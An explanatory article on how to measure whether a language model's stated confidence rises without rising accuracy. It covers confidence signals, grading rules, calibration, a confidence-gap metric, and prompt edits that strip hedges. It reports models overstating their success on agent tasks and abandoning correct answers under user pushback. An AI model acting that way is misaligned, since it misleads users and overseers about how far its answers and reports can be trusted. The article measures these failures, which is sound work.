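# Rising confidence without rising accuracy in language models, and how to measure the gap in production

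## What confidence and correctness mean for a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts, piece by piece, how a text continues. Developers train it on a large amount of writing and then train it further to answer questions, and companies use it to build assistants for customer support, legal search, medical information and other uses. Some answers state a claim flatly, while others add "probably" or a percentage. People who run these assistants sometimes find that the answers have come to sound more confident while the share of correct ones has not changed. Whether this is overconfidence depends on what "confident" and "correct" mean for a language model, and researchers use both words in more than one sense.

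### From the question to the reader

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. They told it to answer only if it knew, and to give just the day and month. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates: 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

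When a user asks a company's assistant a question, the application first wraps it in a prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds every user's question. This often includes a system prompt, which holds standing instructions ("answer in one line", "tell the user when you are unsure"). A chat template then turns all of this text into a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model works with, and inserts markers to separate the user's text from the assistant's. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who work with open models, explains that a chat model is still only continuing a sequence. The last marker usually opens the assistant's turn. If a developer leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Two models built from the same base can need different markers, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically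 worse.

The model then generates its answer token by token, drawing each one from a probability distribution over the possible next tokens. The reader sees only "03-07", not the instructions, the markers or the probabilities, so any impression of certainty has to come from the wording.

### Four readings of confidence

Confidence is a model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers can't read this estimate directly, so they infer it from one of four signals. An engineer can learn little from a claim about a model's confidence without knowing which signal was used.

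Token probability is the probability a model assigns to each piece of text it generates. On a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence is the largest of the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the point where the answer goes, after rescaling them to sum to 1. A free-text answer usually has several tokens, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of their probabilities, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), which keeps a long answer from scoring low just because it is long. The result depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang collected answers from five open models on four question sets, then measured the token probabilities of those same answers after different preceding text. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

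A stated number is the confidence a model writes out when prompted, as a percentage or a figure between 0 and 1. It is easy to collect. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found that models tend to give multiples of five. The number also depends on where the answer appears in the conversation. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models identical answers, in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked for their confidence as a percentage each time. The percentage averaged 18 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

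Some methods mix the two signals by asking the model to judge an answer and reading the token probabilities of that verdict rather than of the answer itself. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ask the model whether an answer is correct and read the probability of the token "true". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reads the probability of each digit the model might write as its score, then averages the possible scores, weighted by those probabilities.

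Uncertainty language covers hedges in ordinary prose, such as "probably", "I think" and "I am not sure". Terranova and colleagues recruited ten people per language and asked them for a lower and an upper bound on how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was. Across the English answers, which ran from very unsure to very sure, the bounds averaged 0.39 and 0.61, so the average range covered more than a fifth of the scale. The ranges also varied by language, with Japanese speakers placing high-certainty phrases lower than the others did. A more basic problem, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), is that hedging may reflect a communication style the model picked up in training and not its actual uncertainty.

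The remaining signal is agreement among repeated samples. Terranova and colleagues asked the model each question ten times and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence score, so seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it requires several model calls per question. It measures how stable an answer is, which doesn't guarantee correctness because a model can give the same wrong answer all ten times.

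The birthday answer shows how much these signals can differ. It contains no hedge, so a reader would take "03-07" as certain. Yet agreement across the three attempts is one in three, the lowest possible. The token probability was very likely low too, because if the model had assigned 0.9 to that date, two further attempts would both have missed it only about one time in a hundred. If the prompt had asked for a percentage and the model had written 90%, that number would have matched the wording but not the samples. An engineer logging "the confidence" of the answer could then have recorded 0.33 or 0.9 with equal justification.

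### What makes an answer correct

None of these confidence signals involves checking an answer against the facts, but judging correctness does. An answer is correct when its claims match the facts, under a marking rule that defines what counts as a match. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct under that rule.

The rule does more work than one might expect. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall, ask for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Their grader (itself a language model) gives four possible marks:

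| Answer | Mark |
|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct |
| 25 | Partially correct: accurate, but not to the detail requested |
| 28.0 | Incorrect |
| Not certain of the exact value without checking a source | Not attempted |

Only 24.8 adds to their accuracy figure. A more lenient rule would give 25 full credit, and for many users 25 would do.

A change in the grading rules can make a wrong answer correct without any change to the model. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised the grading of an earlier benchmark of short factual questions. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282, and a model had answered 8,333. That answer was incorrect under the old grading instructions but is correct under the new ones, which accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

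Their grading rule also separates hedging from correctness, which matters when comparing confidence with accuracy. An answer that names the right people but adds "I'm not sure" counts as correct, a hedged answer that commits to the wrong name counts as incorrect, and a reply that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted. Measured accuracy then depends on whether non-attempts are included, and the difference is large for cautious models. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, attempted only 35.5% of the questions. It got 19.2% of all the questions right and 54.1% of those it attempted, and a dashboard could report either figure as accuracy.

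Some questions have no right answer to compare a response with. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the user has left out, so the right response is to ask for it, and any definite dose is a mistake. The paper sorts such questions into six kinds: those whose answer nobody knows, those built on a false premise, those about events after the model's training, those about personal viewpoint, those missing a needed detail, and those whose intent is unclear. A rule for grading a live assistant must cover all six, because users will ask them.

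### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, or P(correct | confidence = p) = p. For example, 80% of the answers it gives at 0.8 confidence are correct. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy on the same answers, and underconfident when its confidence is lower. These are properties of a set of answers, so one wrong answer at 0.8 is not evidence of a fault. A calibrated model gets one in five of those answers wrong.

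Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models to state their confidence as a number on six question sets. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by nine points. The gap varied with difficulty. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which the models found easy, nearly all of them were underconfident. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, they gave themselves a 34.2% chance of being right, but the actual probability was 9.6%.

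The choice of signal can determine whether a model appears overconfident or underconfident. In Kim and Kang's experiment, token probabilities read after the bare question were below accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set, but for the same answers and marks, they were above accuracy in all 20 when read after the prompt that had produced the answers. No single signal is best in every setting. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 model variants on multiple-choice questions and found that token probability was the best calibrated signal and stated numbers the worst. When they removed the answer options in a smaller check, hedges did better than token probability.

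Discrimination, a separate property, is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Suppose two assistants each answer two questions and get one right. The first reports 50% confidence in both answers, while the second reports 90% in the correct answer and 10% in the wrong one. Both average 50% confidence, which matches their accuracy, but only the second assistant's confidence helps a user tell which answer is correct.

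| | Confidence in the right answer | Confidence in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Assistant B | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated, since half of its answers at 0.5 are correct, but its confidence scores don't show which answer is wrong. Assistant B ranks the two answers perfectly but is badly overconfident. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses a similar pair of cases to argue that calibration and discrimination are logically independent. Subtracting 0.05 from every score would change both assistants' calibration without affecting their discrimination.

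The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that published values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper also simulates a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce errors to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

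Confidence signals can be similarly well calibrated and still differ widely in discrimination. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence, sample agreement and an internal signal, and finds their average distance from accuracy almost equal, at 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037. But sample agreement had more than double the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that accuracy varied much more between its high and low scores. The pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal, so the comparison is not exact. Discrimination is more useful than calibration to a user who wants to know which answers to double-check. A rise in average confidence at constant accuracy, however, is a change in calibration, and it can happen while the ranking of answers stays the same.

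### Knowledge, and why a hallucination is something else

In the plainest sense, a model's knowledge is the set of questions it can answer correctly. Yona and colleagues call the edge of this set the knowledge boundary. Testing whether confidence has risen without a gain in knowledge requires a fixed set-up, because tools can change how many questions a model answers correctly. Haas and colleagues found that the best model they tested answered 55.3% of their questions correctly from memory, and that access to tools such as search brought performance close to perfect.

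Another kind of knowledge is information inside the model about whether a given answer is likely to be right. Researchers look for it in the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes before its output. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a single direction in those activations that separates correct from incorrect responses by 1.88 standard deviations and correlates with accuracy at 0.80, even when the model isn't asked about its confidence. If scores along that direction follow bell curves of equal width for both groups, that separation corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91. *Inside-Out* (2025) similarly defines "hidden knowledge" as facts that a model's internal computations rank better than its output probabilities do. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models have internal information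 that a problem is unsolvable but still fail to abstain.

Yona and colleagues are much less hopeful about how far this extends. They point out that probes trained to detect truth from activations generalise poorly to new material, and that models make some factual errors with high internal confidence. Both positions can be right, because a direction that works well on one set of questions may not work on another, and an assistant's users ask new questions every day. Both sides agree that the text a model generates can convey less about the model's reliability than its activations do. The wording can therefore change while both kinds of knowledge stay the same.

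Hallucination and overconfidence are different faults, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which makes them a kind of error. Yona and colleagues narrow the term to confident errors, so a suitably hedged false statement no longer counts. Jackson and colleagues take the questions a model did not get right and report the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, as its hallucination rate. The calculation uses no measure of confidence. In their test, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had higher accuracy than Claude 4.5 Haiku (39% against 16%), but when it did not get a question right, it was far more likely to give a wrong answer (81% against 26%).

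To judge whether a model is overconfident, we need a record of how often it answers similar questions correctly. Suppose a model gets one birthday in ten right, and it answers a birthday question with "possibly 3 July, but this is little more than a guess". The answer is false, but the hedge roughly matches the model's record. Suppose another model gets four in ten engineering constants right and says that the heating value of coal coke is "certainly 24.8". The answer is true, but the model's record doesn't justify "certainly". If we only counted errors, we would flag the birthday answer and miss the coke answer, though the coke answer is the one whose wording would mislead a user about how far to trust the model's next answer.

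## Why confidence that rises without accuracy points to overconfidence

Suppose an assistant's stated confidence averages 70% in March and 80% in June, and graders find 70% of its answers correct in both months. The assistant has become overconfident, because its average confidence matched its accuracy in March but exceeded it by 10 percentage points in June. But this reasoning depends on conditions that live systems often don't meet.

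### The confidence gap

For any set of answers, let C be the mean confidence on one chosen signal, and let A be the share of those same answers that are correct. The confidence gap is

G = C − A

A positive G means overconfidence on average, and a negative G means underconfidence. Michael and colleagues borrowed this measure from psychology. The nine points of overconfidence they found across eleven models correspond to a G of +0.09.

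If a model is calibrated, G is zero. For example, if it gives 50 answers at a confidence of 0.6 and 50 at 0.8, C is 0.7. Calibration means that 30 of the answers at 0.6 and 40 of those at 0.8 are correct, so A is also 0.7. The same is true for any mix of confidences, because averaging both sides of P(correct | confidence = p) = p over all the answers gives A on the left and C on the right. In a small sample, A and C will differ slightly by chance.

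Between two periods, the change in the gap is the change in confidence minus the change in accuracy:

ΔG = ΔC − ΔA

If a model is calibrated in both periods, G is zero in both, so ΔC must equal ΔA. A model whose average confidence rises by ten points while its accuracy does not change must therefore be miscalibrated in at least one period. In the March and June example, G rises from 0 to +0.10, so the model is overconfident in June. If accuracy had been 80% in both months, G would have risen from −0.10 to 0, and the model would have been underconfident in March.

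A model can still reasonably become more confident when it gets new evidence. Useful evidence lets it correct some wrong answers and gives it better grounds for others, so confidence and accuracy rise together. Neither should change if the evidence is useless. Researchers can therefore test a person or a model by supplying more information and checking whether average confidence and average accuracy change together.

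The test is stricter when the claim stays fixed, as with "my side will win this debate". A calibrated forecaster may grow surer in one debate and less sure in another, but its average confidence over many debates can't change, because the share of debates it wins is the same whether it forecasts early or late.

### Oskamp's judges

The classic demonstration is Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), which tested 32 people, eight of them clinical psychologists and the rest psychology students. They received the life history of a real young man in four stages. After each stage, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the man's behaviour and attitudes and gave their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%.

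| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 33.2% | +7.2 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 39.2% | +16.2 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 46.0% | +17.6 |
| 4 | 27.8% | 52.8% | +25.0 |

Confidence rose by 19.6 points and accuracy by 1.8, so the gap between them grew by 17.8. The judges were already somewhat overconfident after the first stage, and by the last stage their confidence was about twice their accuracy.

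The inference is unusually secure because the questions, the marking key and the confidence scale stayed the same throughout. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If we treat the 800 answers at each stage as independent, the margin of error on the change in accuracy is about four points either way. The answers were not fully independent, since everyone answered the same 25 questions, but it is hard to believe that accuracy rose by twenty points without showing up in the results.

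Oskamp used a single case, and its later stages may well have contained little that was relevant to the questions. If so, a calibrated judge would have stayed at about the same confidence after reading them.

An experiment on language models found a pattern close to Oskamp's second stage, where accuracy dipped while confidence rose. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage of about 37 words. Adding the passage cut accuracy by 12.3 points, yet on average the models rated the problems as easier with it. This result is only suggestive, because a difficulty rating isn't a probability and we can't compute G from it.

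### Debates, where one side must lose

Measuring G normally requires a grader, but Prasad and Nguyen (2025) avoided the need for one in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. They staged 60 policy debates among ten models from 2024 and early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech both models privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. Exactly one side wins each debate, so half of the debaters win whichever side a judge might pick, and A is 50% by construction.

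Mean confidence was 72.9% after the openings, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closings. G therefore grew from about +23 points to +33. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with confidence above 75%.

A strong debater may reasonably expect to beat a weak one, but the weak one should then expect to lose, so their average confidence should still be 50%. Prasad and Nguyen also removed the difference in strength by having each model debate a copy of itself. Confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. In another version, the prompt told both copies that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and their average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. This rise is the smallest of the three but the strongest evidence of overconfidence, because the average started at the correct value and the prompt had given the models that value.

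Two weaknesses limit how far these figures can be trusted. First, the prompt described the number as a bet and asked the models to think of it in dollars, and a stake isn't quite the same as a probability. Still, the models that had been told 50% opened at 50% on average, which suggests they treated the number as a probability. Second, Prasad and Nguyen could not establish who had won, because their AI judges disagreed with one another, and sometimes with themselves when they saw the same debate again. So nobody can say whether the more confident side tended to win, though this doesn't affect G.

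### Confidence during a long task

A coding agent is in a similar position to a debater, since each run ends in success or failure. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) gave ten models 499 software-repair tasks and, after every tool call, asked them for the probability that they would eventually succeed. All ten overestimated their success rate. The mean estimates of every Claude Sonnet model rose as the work went on, and only those of GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, fell substantially.

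With newer agents, confidence can instead fall during a run. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a second instance of the same model watched each run and estimated its chance of success at the 25%, 50% and 75% marks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% of the 100 tasks. Its mean estimates were 58%, 37% and 17%, so G fell from +0.31 to +0.10 to −0.10. Its confidence fell by 46 points on successful runs and 38 points on failed ones, so the decline did not help identify failures.

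Confidence rises as text accumulates in some models but not in others, so the direction of change needs to be measured for each model.

### Hints, pressure and longer reasoning

The most direct test of whether confidence follows information compares real clues with uninformative ones. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with four open models and five methods of measuring confidence. The models played guessing games in which each turn revealed a clue about a secret object or city. The researchers then replaced one real clue with a placebo, such as asking whether the city has people living in it and answering yes.

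Real clues changed confidence significantly in 27 of 40 comparisons, and placebos, which contained no information, did so in 18. Confidence fell in most of those 18, so padding a conversation did not generally make these models more confident. The exceptions were large, though, and depended on how confidence was measured. When it was measured as the probability of "true" as a verdict on the guess, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 73.6% to 85.4% after a placebo about a city, but only to 83.3% after a real clue. Qwen2.5 72B rose from 52.0% to 66.6% after a placebo and to 81.3% after a real clue. An engineer who saw only the Llama scores could not tell which conversation had contained any information.

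When a user pushes back, a model's confidence can rise while its accuracy falls. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama 3.1 8B a question and then argued against its answer. They measured confidence from the token probabilities of each reply. After the pushback, calibration error (the average distance between confidence and accuracy) rose by 20.0, 14.2 and 10.3 points on three question sets, and confidence exceeded accuracy by a wider margin. In 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

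Longer reasoning is a harder case because it often improves answers. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and the calibration error of the models' stated confidence fell by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, which tests short facts, accuracy barely rose and calibration error grew by much more. A plausible explanation is that longer reasoning can help a model derive an answer but can't supply a fact it never learned, such as someone's birthday.

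*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports a similar result on a task where models judge how certain experts are about statements on climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets made overconfidence worse. Reasoning models reached 48.7% accuracy, while a system that searched for evidence reached 89.3%.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes that a model settles early on one hypothesis and then generates text that agrees with it, which raises its confidence without making the answer any more accurate. The idea is reasonable, but the paper's experiment gives it little support. The experiment used only 47 trick questions, and the results for Llama 3.1 8B are inconsistent. The paper reports a gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.25 or more at every reasoning length, alongside calibration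 errors as low as 0.015. Both can't be true of the same answers, because calibration error averages the gaps within groups of answers, and that average can't be smaller than the gap between overall confidence and overall accuracy.

Studies that look only at wrong answers can mislead, because any model with some confidence in its mistakes will look overconfident on them, even if it is perfectly calibrated overall. Mei and colleagues, for example, took the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort and found that calibration error on them grew with more reasoning, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by tracking both right and wrong answers. As a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) reasoned, its confidence in its eventual answer grew at about the same rate in both groups, so the growth carried almost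 no information about which answers were right.

### When the measurements are at fault

Oskamp's scale stayed the same for all four stages. In a production system the scale may change, which can raise C even if the answers stay the same. At the same point in the city guessing game, mean confidence for Llama 3.1 70B was 52.4% when measured by agreement among samples, 71.3% by stated number and 88.2% by the probability of "true". A team that switched from sample agreement to stated numbers would see confidence rise by about 19 points with no change in accuracy.

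Smaller changes can do the same, such as rewording the request for the percentage or using a new table to convert hedges into numbers. ΔG is meaningless after a change of scale, but the new G can still be interpreted on its own if the new scale is meant as a probability.

Accuracy takes more work to measure than confidence. A system can log a confidence score for every answer, but graders usually mark only a small share of them. The team therefore knows average confidence precisely and accuracy only roughly, so it can detect a rise in confidence long before an equal rise in accuracy.

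Suppose graders mark 200 answers in each period and find 75% correct both times. The 95% margin of error on the change is about 8.5 percentage points. The model's true accuracy could therefore have risen by five points, which would justify a five-point rise in confidence. With 2,000 marked answers per period, the margin shrinks to about 2.7 points.

Small samples matter less when the gap is very large. Kaddour and colleagues had only 100 tasks, so GPT-5.2-Codex's 35% success rate is uncertain by about nine points in each direction. But when the model reviewed the finished work, it predicted a 73% success rate, and sampling error can't plausibly explain a 38-point gap.

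### When the mix of questions changes

The average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can change because the model has changed or because its users have started asking different kinds of questions. The mix of questions matters because the gap is larger on some kinds than on others.

Michael and colleagues varied the difficulty of their age-at-death questions, and almost nothing else, by letting the guess be off by up to 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. With a one-year margin, the models' confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by 24.6 points. With a twenty-year margin, the same models were underconfident by 11.5 points, with confidence of 80.5% and a true probability of 92.0%.

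People show this pattern too, and psychologists call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is statistical. If confidence is a noisy estimate of the chance of success, it changes less than that chance does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. In the age test, accuracy ranged over 82 points and confidence over only 46.

Using those averages, we can work out what would happen to an assistant that received only these two kinds of question:

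| Share of hard questions | Mean confidence | Mean accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71.2% | 75.5% | −4.3 |
| 50% | 57.4% | 50.8% | +6.6 |
| 80% | 43.5% | 26.1% | +17.4 |

Every row describes the same model, so a change in what people ask can by itself make an underconfident model badly overconfident on average.

Real shifts in difficulty may have milder effects. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked three models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks from two benchmarks of different difficulty. The gap between estimated and actual success was slightly larger on the harder benchmark, rising from 13 points to 15 for GLM-5.2, from 22 to 24 for Tmax-9B and from 38 to 41 for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen's success rate fell by about half, from 42.0% to 21.6%, so its estimates must have fallen by almost as many points. The age test showed a larger effect, which is a good reason to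 measure the effect on one's own traffic instead of assuming its size.

In these examples, confidence falls as the questions get harder. A change in the mix of questions can also raise confidence while accuracy stays flat. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time on both billing and legal questions, but states 70% confidence on billing and 90% on legal. If legal questions go from a quarter of the traffic to three quarters, mean confidence rises from 75% to 85% while accuracy stays at 80%, so G moves from −0.05 to +0.05.

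The new gap is real, and it will mislead users who rely on the assistant's stated confidence. But it does not come from a change in the model, as comparing the same questions in both periods or splitting the results by topic would show.

### When errors cancel

A model can have a G of zero and still be miscalibrated, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. In the debates where the prompt gave the odds as 50%, opening confidence averaged 50.0%, but individual models ranged from 36.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57.1% for GPT-4o mini.

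Cancellation can make an improvement look like a fault. Suppose an assistant answers equal numbers of two kinds of question and gets 70% of each right:

| | Confidence before | Confidence after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax questions | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Travel questions | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All questions | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The bottom row repeats the March and June example, with confidence up ten points, accuracy flat, and G up from 0 to +0.10. The only change is that the assistant became calibrated on travel questions. It was overconfident about tax from the start, but its underconfidence about travel had cancelled this out in G. A team that reacted by lowering confidence everywhere would undo the improvement on travel and still leave the assistant overconfident about tax.

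### What the pattern proves

The remaining exception is a model that begins underconfident. This isn't a rare case, given how often Michael and colleagues found underconfidence on easy questions. The table shows three models whose confidence rises by ten points while accuracy holds at 75%:

| Confidence | G before | G after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.70 | −0.15 | −0.05 | Still underconfident, but closer to calibrated |
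| 0.70 to 0.80 | −0.05 | +0.05 | Now overconfident |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | +0.05 | +0.15 | More overconfident than before |

The trend lines for the three models would have the same shape on a dashboard. The models differ in their level of confidence relative to their accuracy, which a chart of changes doesn't show.

If confidence rises without accuracy, G rises by the same amount, which means the model has moved towards overconfidence on average. This holds only if the questions, the confidence scale and the marking rule have stayed the same, and there are enough marked answers to rule out a hidden gain in accuracy. The model is overconfident only if G is now above zero. Oskamp's judges were overconfident, since their gap was positive at the start and grew. A model whose confidence went from 0.60 to 0.70 with accuracy at 0.75 is still underconfident, and its users are better served than before.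 G doesn't show what raised the confidence in either case, because an edit to the prompt template can produce the same figures as a change in the model.

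## How a prompt or template edit raises confidence without changing knowledge

Suppose a travel company runs an assistant whose prompt template includes the sentence "Say when you are unsure." Customers complain that the answers sound evasive, so an engineer replaces it with "Answer directly, without qualifiers." One answer might change like this:

| | Old template | New template |
|---|---|---|
| Question | When did the Severn Bridge open? | When did the Severn Bridge open? |
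| Answer | I think it opened in 1966, but I'm not certain of the year. | It opened in 1966. |
| Mark | Correct | Correct |

The model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, are the same under both templates, and the new sentence contains no facts about bridges. Both answers correctly give 1966, so a grader would score them the same. The only difference is that the second answer has no hedge, so a reader who might have given the first a 60% chance of being right will take the second as close to certain.

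The other signals may behave differently. If the model says 1966 in six samples out of ten under either template, sample agreement stays at 0.6. Token probability may change because it depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang found this dependence when they scored identical answers after different prompts. Two teams logging different signals could therefore disagree about whether the edit raised confidence.

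Suppose a model gives 100 answers and, under the old template, hedges half of them. Readers rate the model's confidence at 0.6 for the hedged answers and 0.9 for the unhedged ones. If those ratings match the model's accuracy, 30 of the 50 hedged answers and 45 of the 50 unhedged ones are correct. Mean confidence and accuracy are then both 0.75, and the confidence gap is zero. The new template removes every hedge without changing any claims. Readers now rate all 100 answers at 0.9, but 75 are still correct, so the gap is +0.15.

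The edit also eliminates discrimination. Under the old template, the AUROC was 0.70, and a customer who double-checked only the hedged answers would have caught 20 of the 25 mistakes. Under the new one, every answer is stated with the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. The ranking is lost because the edit raises only the low scores, until they match the rest. Raising all the scores equally would have preserved it.

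All of this assumes that hedged answers were less likely to be correct than the others. If 45 of the 50 hedged answers were correct too, then accuracy was 0.90 all along and the old template made the assistant sound underconfident. In that case, the same edit would have fixed the calibration without depriving customers of a useful warning.

### Separate signals inside the model

A model's stated confidence is only loosely tied to its chance of being right. This seems to be partly because models represent the two separately. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar found the direction in a model's activations that tracks accuracy. They also looked for a direction that tracks stated confidence, by asking models how confident they were of answering a question correctly without having them answer it.

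On new questions, the first direction explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence. But the two directions were almost perpendicular, so moving along one barely changes the position along the other. Their cosine was below 0.04 in every layer, compared with 1 for identical directions.

Miao and Ungar then pushed the activations along a confidence direction while the model was stating its confidence. For Mistral 7B on maths problems, mean stated confidence was 64.7% without any push, 23.1% with the strongest push down and 99.0% with the strongest push up. To build the direction, they asked each question under eleven prompts that called for different levels of confidence, and kept the questions where changing the prompt was enough to move stated confidence from below 25% to above 75%.

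Perpendicular directions show that stated confidence can change without changing accuracy. A prompt edit may still change both, because new text changes the activations in many directions at once.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a model that raise stated confidence. Two models answered factual questions and then, in a separate step, rated each answer from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced the wrong answers with the true ones, kept the rest of the text identical, and concentrated on cases where this swap made the model lean much less towards a high rating. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections between the model's components were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect, and cutting them removed 74% to 79% of it. The most important components were in the middle and late layers, and were largely the same across all three question sets.

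Adjusting ten of these components cut the calibration error of Qwen2.5 3B on one question set from 49.2 points to 11.1. The model had already given its answers, so its accuracy could not have changed. The result is weaker evidence about discrimination, because calibration error would also fall if the model gave every answer the same suitably low rating. The search also used only the cases where the truth reduced the model's confidence, so it may have missed whatever causes overconfidence in other cases.

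The models in these two papers are small. Miao and Ungar studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues studied two with 3 billion and ran a check on one with 7 billion. A company using a much larger commercial model can't assume it has the same internal layout, and usually can't access the activations to find out.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested the behaviour of larger models, including GPT-4o and a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence, then decided in a later step whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know." Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness in nearly every combination of model and question set. Its AUROC for predicting correctness was only 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80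 for token probability.

If a model's stated confidence largely reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, then telling it to commit, for example with "answer directly", should raise that confidence regardless of how likely the answer is to be correct. This is an inference from Kumaran's result and needs to be tested separately.

Confidence signals can also move in opposite directions. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked four of them through the same conversations, mostly with Qwen2.5 7B. As the user kept talking, stated confidence fell even when accuracy was flat or rising, while the token probability of the answer often rose on the same turns. One extra user message improved the calibration of stated confidence but worsened that of token probability.

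### How much a demand for directness cuts hedging

*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), an experiment by a high-school student, tests an edit similar to the one in the travel example. It put 100 questions to GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three wordings, for a total of 900 responses. One wording invited caveats, another was the bare question, and the last added "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o mini scored the hedging in each response from 0 (none) to 4 (the response avoids committing to anything).

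| Mean hedging score | Caveats invited | Bare question | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Questions of opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| All questions | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.21 |

The demand reduced hedging to almost the same low level in all three models. Claude Haiku 4.5 hedged the most when the prompt invited caveats, at 1.99, and fell the furthest, to 0.26. One of its responses stated that eating meat is unethical, then added that leaving out the qualifiers had been misleading. This was the only one of the 900 responses to include a criticism of its own bluntness.

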